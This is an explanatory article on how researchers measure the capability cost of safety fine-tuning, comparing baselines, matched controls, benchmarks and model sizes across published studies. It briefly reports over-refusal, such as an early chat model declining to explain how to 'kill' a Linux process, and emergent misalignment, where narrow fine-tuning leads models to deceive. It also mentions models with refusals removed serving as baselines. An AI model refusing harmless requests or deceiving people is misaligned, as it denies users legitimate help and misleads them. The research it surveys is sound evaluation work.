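# Testing whether safety fine-tuning leaves a language model's capabilities intact: baselines, benchmarks and model size

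## What safety fine-tuning is and why its cost is measured

Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to make an existing language model refuse harmful requests, resist manipulation or lose hazardous knowledge. Developers who train a model this way usually also claim that it can still do everything it could do before. That claim is about capability, which is what a model can do when it is prompted well and attempts the task, rather than what it does by default. A model that refuses to explain a chemical reaction, for example, may or may not still be able to explain it. Capability retention is how much of its capability a model keeps through safety fine-tuning, and researchers measure it by comparing test results from before and after.

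### From raw text to a model that refuses

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its internal connections, also called parameters) so that it predicts the next piece of text better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. When asked for the capital of France, for example, it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if completing a list of quiz questions (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training).

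Instruction tuning fixes this by training the model further on questions paired with good answers, so it learns to reply that the capital of France is Paris. Many developers publish the result as an "instruct" model, and much published safety research starts from one of these instead of a base model.

Safety fine-tuning usually takes one of three forms. One is supervised fine-tuning on refusals, which works like instruction tuning, except that the model learns to imitate refusals or careful answers to harmful requests.

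In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. They also penalize changes that move the language model too far from its original behavior.

Preference optimisation does not use a separate reward model. Its best-known version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

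Safety training is seldom a separate step. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) followed an open post-training recipe. Its supervised stage used 2.15 million conversations, about 150,000 of them safety examples, and the preference stage that followed used 270,000 pairs, about 26,000 of them for safety. Commercial recipes are more complicated. Lambert writes that by 2026 the leading models went through many rounds of training, and that some developers trained separate specialist models and then combined their skills in a final one. It can be hard to say which model in such a process was the one "before safety".

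### Benchmarks, scores and baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a score is the result under that rule. The score is often the percentage of correct answers, but for translation, a common score measures how closely the wording matches a human translation. MMLU consists of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer. A benchmark suite is the set of benchmarks used to judge capability retention.

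Scores also depend on how the tester prompts the model. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task, while a few-shot prompt also includes a few solved examples before it, which can raise the score considerably without any change to the model.

The baseline is the model whose score is used for comparison. If a model scores 72 on MMLU after safety training, we need its earlier score, say 73.5, to tell how much the training lowered it. A good score also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful outside the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put leading models above 90% on MMLU and above 80% on GPQA, but the same chapter warned of an "evaluation gap", because test results often overstate how well a system performs in real work.

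### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the capability lost because of safety or alignment training; "safety tax" is the same idea applied to safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a subtraction:

alignment tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after)

Here Φ is the model's score on a chosen evaluation suite. A positive tax is a loss, and a negative one is a gain.

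Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 safety examples. Its score on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests, rose from 44.83 to 90.48. Its IFEval score fell from 64.33 to 57.30, a tax of 7.03 points, and its MMLU score fell from 73.50 to 72.00, a tax of 1.50. Its GPQA score did not change. When they fine-tuned another open model, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the same way, its GPQA score rose from 22.90 to 24.58. By the formula, that is a tax of −1.68, but GPQA has four answer options, so both scores are about what guessing would produce.

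The definition measures the tax in points rather than as a proportion of the original score. The Qwen model's score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, fell from 3.33 to 0.79, a tax of only 2.54 points, even though the model lost three quarters of its correct answers. The definition also depends on what "before" means. In Sun and colleagues' formula, it means the pretrained model, but their experiments measure the loss from instruct models. The instruct model is the more informative baseline for a claim about safety training because it is the parent checkpoint, the exact model from which safety fine-tuning started.

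Teaching a model to refuse can make it worse at unrelated tasks, such as following formatting instructions. Sun and colleagues explore interference as one explanation. The same weights serve many purposes, so an adjustment that makes refusals more likely can disturb something else the model had learned. They also list other causes, including poorly chosen data, badly calibrated refusals, training settings and the sensitivity of the benchmarks. Some apparent losses come from over-refusal, the refusing of harmless requests. Lambert reproduces a reply from an early chat model that would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process, saying that harming living beings is wrong.

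None of this means that safety fine-tuning must reduce capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, treats the tax as trade-offs that appear under particular ways of training and testing. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that a gain in one requires a loss in the other.

### Two early measurements

Early research gave mixed results on whether making a model safer reduces its capabilities. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, studied models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Its main intervention was to put a prompt of about 4,600 words before each task rather than train the models. The prompt contained invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate, and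 the paper described its aims as "helpful, honest, and harmless". The researchers ran each model on the same tests with and without the prompt. This comparison is unusually clean because the model's weights are identical in both cases.

The effect depended on model size. On two tests of writing short Python functions, the smaller models did markedly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. Askell and colleagues suggest that the long prompt confused the small models. Anthropic researchers saw a similar split by size in 2022, using reinforcement learning instead of a prompt. On a third test, Lambada, in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size. But trivial changes in formatting moved Lambada scores far more than the prompt did, so the small drop is weak evidence.

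A prompt is also a mild intervention, and this one contained no example of the assistant refusing a harmful request. Askell and colleagues said that more intensive methods might still reduce a model's capabilities.

The following year OpenAI reported such a loss in capability. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a base model, into InstructGPT by supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF, using demonstrations and rankings from about 40 contractors. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, but ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered the scores on several public language benchmarks. The table gives the few-shot results for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters.

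| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After ordinary RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

The last column shows the results of a remedy. During reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues mixed in pretraining updates, which raised the probability the model gave to ordinary pretraining text. This eliminated a drop of almost 18 points on SQuADv2 and reduced a 13-point drop on translation to 3 points, while the contractors' preference for the model hardly changed. A simpler method, strengthening the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, did not work. On the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the usual size failed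 to restore the scores.

Mixing in pretraining data seems to repair the losses less completely when the model sees no solved examples first. On zero-shot DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.53 and the model with pretraining data mixed in scored 15.23. On zero-shot SQuADv2, the scores were 64.30 and 59.85. The paper's summary describes the losses on public benchmarks as minimal, which fits most of the few-shot results but understates the zero-shot losses.

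InstructGPT was also not a safety-tuned model in the strict sense. The contractors' instructions during training put helpfulness to the user first, and the finished models would mostly comply with harmful requests. The experiment showed that training on human preferences can damage unrelated abilities and that changing the training method can undo much of the damage. Later experiments examined the separate question of how much capability a model loses when it is taught to refuse requests.

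### Why developers care about the size of the tax

The usual argument for measuring the tax is that it affects whether developers adopt a technique. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption", and that a tax gives people a reason to use models that are more capable but less aligned. Tice and colleagues make the same point four years later, and they include the trouble of implementing a method in its tax, along with the lost capability. Neither paper offers data on what developers adopt. The argument is still plausible, given that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes commercial pressure that may lead developers to put speed ahead of managing risk.

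If developers' adoption of a safety method depends on how much capability the model loses, overstating that loss can put them off a method that would have barely reduced the model's capabilities. Understating it leaves users with a worse model, and may discredit the method once they notice.

Anyone testing capability retention therefore has to answer three questions, the first of which is what baseline to use. The benchmark table for InstructGPT uses plain GPT-3, but the reinforcement learning started from a supervised model that had trained for two epochs (passes through the demonstrations) with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The table has no column for that model, so the published figures show the capability loss from the whole procedure and can't isolate the loss from reinforcement learning, its last stage.

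The measured loss of capability depends on which benchmarks are used. Tice and colleagues added stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. This safety intervention comes before fine-tuning, but its effect on capabilities is tested the same way. The average score over seven benchmarks fell by between 2 and 4 points. For the version with the added text throughout pretraining, the score on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, fell from 85% to 74%, while the score on IFEval stayed at 62%. Without ARC Easy, that version's average loss would have looked smaller.

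The size of a measured loss is uncertain. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting conditions can end with somewhat different scores, and a finite set of test questions adds noise. Tice and colleagues could not repeat their runs, each of which took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so they could not say how much of the 2 to 4 point loss was due to chance. They judged the loss to be minimal. Someone has to decide whether a loss of that size should count as minimal, preferably before seeing the scores.

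## Which model the tuned model should be compared with

To say that safety fine-tuning cost a model nothing is to make a claim about cause and effect. The claim concerns the gap between the tuned model's score and the score the same model would have had without the safety training:

tax = S(without safety training) − S(with safety training)

Here S is the score on a benchmark suite. Testers can measure the score with safety training directly. To estimate the score without it, they need a baseline, which is another model that scores roughly what the tuned model would have scored. A poor baseline gives a wrong tax however carefully the testers run the benchmarks.

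Most papers compare the tuned model with its parent checkpoint. According to *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which proposes a way to make reasoning models safer, defining the tax this way "directly attributes the reasoning degradation to the safety-alignment process". That is true if "safety alignment" means all training after the parent checkpoint. But in *SAVeR$^2$* that training includes a fine-tuning warm-up that teaches the model a new way of reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning. Either stage could affect the model's performance in mathematics for reasons that have little to do with safety, because any further training changes the weights.

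"Without the safety training" is also ambiguous. It can mean no further training at all, or the same amount of training on something else. A developer who is choosing between releasing the parent and releasing the tuned model should compare those two. A developer who will run a final round of training anyway, and is deciding whether to include safety examples, needs a matched control: a model trained in the same way and for as long as the safety-tuned one, but without the safety content. So does a researcher who wants to know whether learning to refuse harms reasoning. The two comparisons fit together:

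S(parent) − S(tuned) = [S(parent) − S(control)] + [S(control) − S(tuned)]

The first bracket is the loss from this kind of further training, whatever it teaches. The second is the loss from the safety content. Suppose the parent scores 63, the control 58 and the tuned model 56. The total loss is 7 points, 5 from further training and 2 from the safety content. A developer could probably recover some of the 5 with gentler training, but recovering the other 2 would take different safety examples.

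### Five candidate baselines

| Baseline | What the difference measures | What else it mixes in |
|---|---|---|
| Parent checkpoint | Everything that happened after the parent | The effects of further training as such, including its length, intensity and writing style |
| Same recipe without the safety data | What the safety examples contributed to a larger mix | A shorter training run, unless other examples fill the gap |
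| Parent plus an equal amount of ordinary fine-tuning | Safety content, relative to the content that replaced it | Whatever the replacement examples teach |
| "Helpful-only" model | All the safety training in a developer's recipe | Any other differences between the two versions |
| Developer's released chat model | The gap between two complete recipes | All of the developer's data and methods, including its own safety training |

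Leaving the safety data out of the recipe works well when that data is a small part of a large mix. In the post-training recipe that Tice and colleagues followed, safety examples made up about 7% of the supervised conversations, so deleting them would hardly shorten training. If they made up a quarter, the tester would need to replace them with other examples.

The best replacement examples resemble the safety examples in length, format and origin. If the control is trained on mathematics problems instead, it may get better at mathematics, and the safety-tuned model will look worse by comparison. Training the control on badly written text may reduce its capabilities, which would make the safety training appear harmless.

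A helpful-only model has learned to follow instructions and is meant to have had no safety training. Outsiders can rarely get one to use as a baseline for a commercial model, though it seems ideal for that purpose. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) point out in *Who Pays More for Safety?* that developers withhold these models, and that the models may have had some safety training anyway. Developers typically build them for adversarial testing, so nobody has made sure that they differ from the released model only in safety.

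The released chat model is the weakest of the five baselines for measuring how much capability a model loses through safety training. Suppose a research team trains a public base model to be safe and finds that it scores the same as the developer's own chat version. The developer's version had safety training too, so both models may have lost the same amount of capability. If the team's model scores lower, the reason may be that the team had less data. The comparison can help someone choose between the two models, but it gives little evidence of how safety training affected either.

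Researchers also compare their models with models tuned by rival safety methods, which shows which method reduces capabilities less but not how much either reduces them. Some comparisons are with models of other sizes, which show how large a loss is relative to the difference in capability between sizes.

### A worked example: the Safety Tax experiment

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a developer makes a reasoning model safe. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Other researchers had made the paper's main model, s1.1-32B, by training Qwen-32B-instruct, an ordinary instruct model with 32 billion parameters, on questions with worked-out reasoning. This makes s1.1-32B the parent checkpoint, and Qwen-32B-instruct is one step further back.

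Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the parent, each on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. They trained one on SafeChain, a dataset in which the model reasons at length about the request before declining, and the other on DirectRefusal, which they built. Every DirectRefusal example contains the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.

Both runs adjusted all the model's weights and went through the 1,000 examples five times. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, started at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and declined over the run. The team tested each model on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME24), on GPQA, and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. To measure safety, they sent each model 1,000 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and counted the harmful answers with an automatic classifier.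 All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct (original) | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B (parent checkpoint) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| Parent + SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |
| Parent + DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |

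Safety training with SafeChain lowered average accuracy by 7.09 points relative to the parent checkpoint, and training with DirectRefusal lowered it by 30.91. Relative to the original instruct model, Qwen-32B-instruct, the SafeChain version is 15.55 points better and the DirectRefusal version is 8.27 points worse. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise the SafeChain model as a big improvement on Qwen-32B-instruct, even though the safety training removed almost a third of the accuracy gained from reasoning training.

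The choice of baseline also changes the safety result. SafeChain roughly halved the parent model's rate of harmful answers, but the resulting model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the original instruct model. Compared with that original, the whole procedure increased capability but reduced safety.

(The averages also hide how few questions are involved. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's ten-point drop there is three problems, and those three account for nearly half of the 7.09-point loss.)

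The parent model is the right baseline for measuring the total loss of capability, but Huang and colleagues did not also train a copy of s1.1-32B on 1,000 new examples unrelated to safety as a control. They therefore can't separate the effect of the safety content from that of five passes through 1,000 unfamiliar texts.

DirectRefusal's examples teach the model to refuse harmful requests, but they also teach it to think for only a single sentence. A reasoning model that carries this habit into a competition problem will do badly even if it has learned nothing about harm. A control could use 1,000 harmless questions, each with one fixed short thought and a direct answer. If that control also lost 25 points, most of the apparent loss from safety training would be due to teaching the model not to reason. The control would also have taken little compute, since the DirectRefusal run took about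 10 minutes on eight high-end chips and the SafeChain run about 15.

Results for two other reasoning models, both also derived from Qwen-32B-instruct, suggest that the training itself did some of the damage. After SafeChain training, LIMO32B's GPQA score fell from 49.49 to 41.41, while its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since the model became no safer by this measure, added safety can hardly explain the loss. The same training cut DeepSeek32B's GPQA score by only 1.01 points and its rate of harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspected that this was because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so the text was already close to what DeepSeek32B would produce.

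### Why an earlier experiment found no loss

*SafeChain* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, had reached the opposite conclusion, that training on the data made models safer and preserved their performance on all six mathematics and coding benchmarks tested. Jiang, Xu and colleagues trained two smaller DeepSeek reasoning models, R1-7B and R1-8B. For comparison, they also trained each model on WJ-40K, which pairs the same 40,000 requests with answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that does not write out its reasoning. The last row gives the percentage of safe answers on StrongREJECT.

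| Benchmark | R1-7B (parent) | R1-7B + SafeChain | R1-7B + WJ-40K | R1-8B (parent) | R1-8B + SafeChain | R1-8B + WJ-40K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 79.5 | 75.7 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 69.7 |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 86.6 | 83.2 | 70.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 16.7 |
| HumanEval | 39.0 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 45.1 | 54.9 | 51.2 |
| MBPP | 38.9 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 28.3 | 29.9 | 28.6 |
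| LiveCodeBench | 39.3 | 39.6 | 14.5 | 40.4 | 40.5 | 17.4 |
| Safe answers | 36.4 | 53.4 | 95.2 | 46.6 | 62.3 | 98.1 |

"Preserved" slightly overstates the result, since R1-7B solved two fewer AIME problems and R1-8B scored 3.4 points lower on MATH-500. But the results show nothing like the across-the-board drop in the Safety Tax experiment.

Huang and colleagues made five passes over 1,000 examples from the dataset, all harmful requests. Jiang and colleagues made two passes over all 40,000 examples in the same dataset, 55% of which were harmless requests that the model should answer. Their learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the rate Huang and colleagues used. Their models lost less capability even though they processed 80,000 examples in total, compared with 5,000 in the Safety Tax experiment, so the amount of training does not explain the difference.

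The remaining possible explanations are the gentler learning rate, the harmless requests, and the match between the data and the models. The match has the best support. A larger model from the same DeepSeek family as R1-7B and R1-8B wrote the SafeChain answers, and DeepSeek32B, also from that family, lost only a point even under the harsher settings of the Safety Tax experiment. But the studies also differ in model size and most of their benchmarks, and neither team changed one factor at a time.

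Comparing a tuned model with its parent can also mislead in the other direction, as the HumanEval row shows. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python functions, and R1-7B's score rose from 39.0 to 63.4 after SafeChain training. Examples about harmful requests seem unlikely to teach Python. The score rose almost as much, to 62.2, after training on WJ-40K, so the cause is probably something the two runs shared, such as the harmless requests or a change in how the model formats its output. Without the WJ-40K run, a reader might have credited the whole gain to SafeChain's reasoning.

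WJ-40K also partly controls for the style of the answers. It contains the same requests as SafeChain, so the answers must explain why R1-7B's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, held steady with SafeChain but fell from 39.3 to 14.5 with WJ-40K. The control is only partial because the WJ-40K models also became much safer, and some of the extra loss may have come from the stronger safety training.

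Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) later tested the style explanation more directly in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They trained s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the main model in the Safety Tax experiment, on three safety datasets as written. Then they had s1.1-7B rewrite the datasets' thoughts and answers in its own words, and trained a fresh copy on the rewritten data with the same settings. They kept the original passage when the rewrite was too long or drifted into commentary. The table shows average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks. Before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 57.8.

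| Safety dataset | As written | Rewritten by the model | Share of the loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% |

Average safety scores changed little. The largest drop was for DirectRefusal, from 99.5 to 96.3. So about three quarters of DirectRefusal's large capability loss came from how its examples were written, and the model could learn to refuse almost as reliably without that part of the loss. Wording may not be the only cause, because a model asked to restate a one-sentence thought will probably also make it longer. For STAR-1, style explains only a small part of the loss.

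Even with the rewritten data, the models scored 9 to 16 points below the parent. Xie and colleagues did not train on harmless examples in the model's own words either, so it is still unknown how much of the remaining loss is due to safety content.

### Controls that differ only in the content

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the design these experiments lack, although its benchmark is for a different problem. That problem is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow dataset of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 such datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a second copy of each model, with the same settings and random seed, on a benign companion dataset that had the same prompts but good answers.

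If the model trained on wrong financial advice starts to deceive people and its companion does not, the topic, the prompt format and fine-tuning itself can't explain the difference, because the two models differed only in the answers they were trained on. The companions showed almost no increase in misbehavior.

Domingues and colleagues also measured capability separately, using science questions, grade-school mathematics and IFEval. They flagged any model that lost more than five points while becoming more misaligned, because a less competent model can give answers that merely look misaligned. Ministral-3-14B, the model with the largest rise in misbehavior, lost 6.67 points. Because that figure compares the fine-tuned models with their parent rather than with their companions, we cannot tell from it whether the bad answers or the fine-tuning itself reduced capability.

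Safety researchers can't copy this design exactly. Safety fine-tuning pairs harmful requests with refusals, so a companion dataset with the same prompts and different answers would teach the model to comply and wouldn't be a neutral control. A more practical option is to replace the harmful prompts with harmless ones and keep the source, format and length of the answers the same. SafeChain already has suitable data, with 17,888 harmful requests and 22,112 harmless ones. The same DeepSeek model wrote all the answers, which then went through the same safety filter. A tester could train one copy of a model on the harmful requests and another on an equal number of harmless ones. Jiang and colleagues trained only on the full mixture.

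#### Pretraining the model twice

The most thorough control is a second model trained from scratch without the safety intervention. This is the only way to test interventions that start in pretraining, because no parent checkpoint exists.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares models of 1.7 billion parameters that were pretrained on different data. The baseline learned from ordinary web text. For the other models, the researchers scored the text for harmfulness and kept only the safest, then added harmful passages rewritten as careful educational material, and finally added refusals and moral lessons. All the models then went through nearly the same instruction tuning, which included ordinary safety examples. The difference between them therefore shows what the pretraining changes added to conventional safety training.

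| Pretraining text | Average of nine benchmarks | GSM8K | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 42.8 | 7.0 | 35.2 | 27.4 |
| Safest text only | 42.7 | 5.7 | 34.6 | 27.1 |
| + rewritten harmful text | 43.5 | 7.7 | 33.0 | 28.7 |
| + refusals and moral lessons | 42.9 | 4.7 | 33.3 | 28.8 |

The averages are almost identical, and the paper reports no loss of performance. However, the GSM8K score fell from 7.0 to 4.7, meaning the model solved about a third fewer grade-school mathematics problems. The starting score was so low that it could have fallen by at most 7 points.

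The paper's most striking safety result is a fall in the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%, measured after the models had undergone further, harmless fine-tuning. The model with the 8.4% rate was also trained on text with inserted warning tags, and the capability table has no row for it. The table's last row is for the version trained without the tags, which had a 20.0% attack success rate. The finding of no degradation therefore doesn't cover the model with the lowest attack rate.

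Even a comparison of two pretrained models can reflect differences other than safety. Rewriting web text as lessons and conversations may make it better training material in general, which could explain why the average rose to 43.5 at that stage. To check, the researchers would need a model trained on harmless text rewritten in the same way.

Tice and colleagues compared several versions of their 6.9-billion-parameter model. Adding stories about well-behaved AI systems lowered average scores by 2 to 4 points. Each version went through the same post-training, but some matched the baseline more closely than others.

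| Version | Average of seven benchmarks | MMLU | PIQA | Other differences from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.66 | – |
| AI-related text filtered out | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.65 | Repeats of other text fill the gap |
| Stories throughout pretraining | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.55 | Training text in a different order |
| Stories in the last tenth of training | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.58 | Same pretraining checkpoint as the baseline |
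| Stories after training | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.63 | One billion extra tokens of training |

(A token is a word or piece of a word, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning.) The version with stories in the last tenth of training gives the cleanest comparison, because its training was identical to the baseline's until then. Its average score fell by 2 points, but its MMLU score fell by 6. The version with stories throughout lost the most, though Tice and colleagues note that the different order of its training text may have contributed.

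The researchers also trained a model that could have shown whether the good behavior in the stories caused the drop in capability. It received the same amount of synthetic text about AI systems, but in these documents the systems behaved badly. If it had lost as many points as the others, the cause would have been synthetic text about AI in general, not the good behavior. But the researchers left this model out of the paper's main capability table.

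### When no version without safety training exists

Many of the best-known open models have no publicly available chat version without safety training. Outsiders can't repeat the training with the safety data left out, because the developers keep that data private. The base model, where one is available, is a poor substitute because it can't hold a coherent conversation. Yoon and colleagues faced this problem when they asked whether safety training disadvantages speakers of some languages more than others. They used versions of four open models with the refusal behavior removed and most other abilities intact.

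The researchers gave both versions of each model harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. They used 300 prompts in each of six languages. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which version's answer was more helpful. The "Safety Cost" is the rate at which the judge preferred the version without refusals, so 50% means no overall preference. The researchers then subtracted the Safety Cost in English from the Safety Cost in each other language.

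| Model | Cost in English | Average extra cost in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | +19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | +10.9 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | +0.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4% | −10.3 points |

The paper concludes that non-English users "consistently bear a higher Safety Cost", but its results support this for two of the four models. The gap is close to zero for Llama, and for Qwen3 the cost is higher for English users. The researchers argue that Qwen3's safety training often doesn't take effect outside English.

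Where the gap exists, it seems to come from safety training. On ordinary prompts that should not trigger caution, the gap shrank from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5. Subtracting the English figure also helps, because it cancels any damage that removing refusals did equally in every language.

The measured effect in a single language is harder to trust. Taken at face value, the 17.5% figure means that safety training made Gemma far more helpful in English. More likely, removing the refusals also damaged the model somewhat. On ordinary multilingual tasks, the altered Gemma scored about 2.5 points lower than the released one in English and 4.8 points lower in Chinese. A tester who used the altered model as a capability baseline would wrongly conclude that safety training had raised Gemma's scores by those amounts.

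The removal of refusals can also be incomplete. The altered Gemma gave unsafe answers to 84% of harmful English prompts, but the altered Llama did so for only 30%. Llama's small language gap may partly reflect a baseline that was still refusing. If safety training made a model lose knowledge, removing its refusals will not restore it. Both versions would then fail the same questions, and the comparison would show no loss. A tester who has to use such a baseline should therefore publish its scores on ordinary tasks next to those of the released model, and should not treat a small difference as proof that nothing was lost.

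Researchers can also rebuild the comparison on a smaller scale. Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of the base version of Qwen3-8B on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, adding 20,000 safety examples for one copy and 20,000 ordinary examples for the other. The second copy is a matched control, except that the safety examples were all in English while the ordinary ones covered all six languages. This difference should have made safety training look more damaging to capabilities outside English, because the safety-tuned copy had less practice in the other languages.

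The researchers found the opposite. The capability loss was larger in English (57.9%) than in the four other languages they could test (41.6% on average), as it had been for the larger Qwen3 model with its refusals removed. The two methods gave different results for Chinese, where the loss was 16.4 points below English in the matched pair but only 1.8 points below in the larger model. The researchers attribute this difference to heavier Chinese safety training in the released model, which a small reconstruction with public data could not reproduce.

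## Comparing with models of equal size and with larger models

Safety papers often report scores for models other than the parent checkpoint, some about the same size as the tuned model and others several times larger. When the tuned model outscores a much larger one, the strength of this as evidence that safety training did no harm depends on the parent's score.

### What equal size holds fixed

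An equal-parameter comparison is between models with the same number of weights. Such models need roughly the same amount of memory. At the usual 16 bits per weight, any model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes. Ordinary ("dense") models of equal size also need roughly the same computation per token, because they use nearly all their weights for every token they read or write.

Two models of the same size can differ in many other ways. One may have trained on ten times as much text, or on better text, and may be two years newer. A comparison with an unrelated model of the same size therefore mostly shows which developer trained the better model.

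Models of equal size can also differ in how long they reason, and so in how much compute they use per answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b are open reasoning models that users can set to low, medium or high effort. The company fine-tuned both to make gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies whether a piece of text breaks a written content policy supplied as input. This fine-tuning is for a safety task rather than for refusal, but the test of capability retention is the same. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives average scores on MMMLU, a translation of MMLU into 14 languages.

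| Reasoning effort | 20b parent | 20b tuned | 120b parent | 120b tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 67.0 | 72.2 | 74.1 | 78.1 |
| Medium | 73.5 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| High | 75.7 | 76.8 | 81.3 | 80.9 |

Going from low to high effort raised the 20b parent's score by 8.7 points without changing its weights. That gain is larger than the 5.6-point gap between the two parents at high effort. The smaller parent at high effort also scored higher than the larger one at low effort.

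Testers should therefore compare reasoning models at the same effort setting. Even that may not be enough, because fine-tuning can change how long a model reasons at a given setting. The tuned 20b model gained 5.2 points at low effort but only 1.1 at high effort, as we would expect if it had learned to think longer when set to "low". OpenAI's report doesn't include the token counts needed to check this.

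#### Mixture-of-experts models

"Size" is ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its weights into blocks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The memory it needs depends on the total number of weights, while the computation per token depends on the number used for that token, called the active parameters.

Both gpt-oss models work this way. The larger one has about 117 billion parameters and uses about 5 billion for each token, while the smaller has about 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion. The larger model is between five and six times the size of the smaller by total parameters, but only about 1.4 times by active parameters.

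*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) examines how the effort of aligning a model grows with its size. Canale notes that total and active parameter counts differ by a factor of ten or more in most recent leading open models, and suggests placing dense and mixture-of-experts models on a common scale of training compute or general capability instead. Testers who do compare by size should report both counts.

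#### Methods that add weights

Some safety methods make the model slightly larger. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. In Canale's experiments, the adapter was 0.3% of the size of a 72-billion-parameter model and under 2% of the size of a half-billion-parameter model. Developers can usually merge a trained adapter into the original weights, which returns the model to its original size.

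Merging is impossible if the adapter has to switch on and off. In *SafeRI*, Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a detector that monitors an answer as the model generates it and turns on a safety adapter when the next words seem likely to be unsafe. Their models take both images and text.

An adapter adds few weights, but they increase the model's capacity, which may explain why a tuned model beats its parent. An adapter can also disrupt the model regardless of what its training examples are about. The matched control is the same adapter in the same layers, trained for as long on ordinary data. Ma and colleagues' main results compare the gated adapter with the parent model and an always-on version, but not with an adapter trained on ordinary data.

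### Does beating a larger model show that nothing was lost?

If a developer's safety-tuned model with 8 billion parameters outscores a model with 70 billion, that result alone does not show that the safety training did little or no harm to its capabilities. Some might infer otherwise because larger models of one family usually score higher. They would expect the 70-billion-parameter model to score well above what a model with 8 billion parameters normally reaches, so a tuned model that outscores it would seem unlikely to have lost much.

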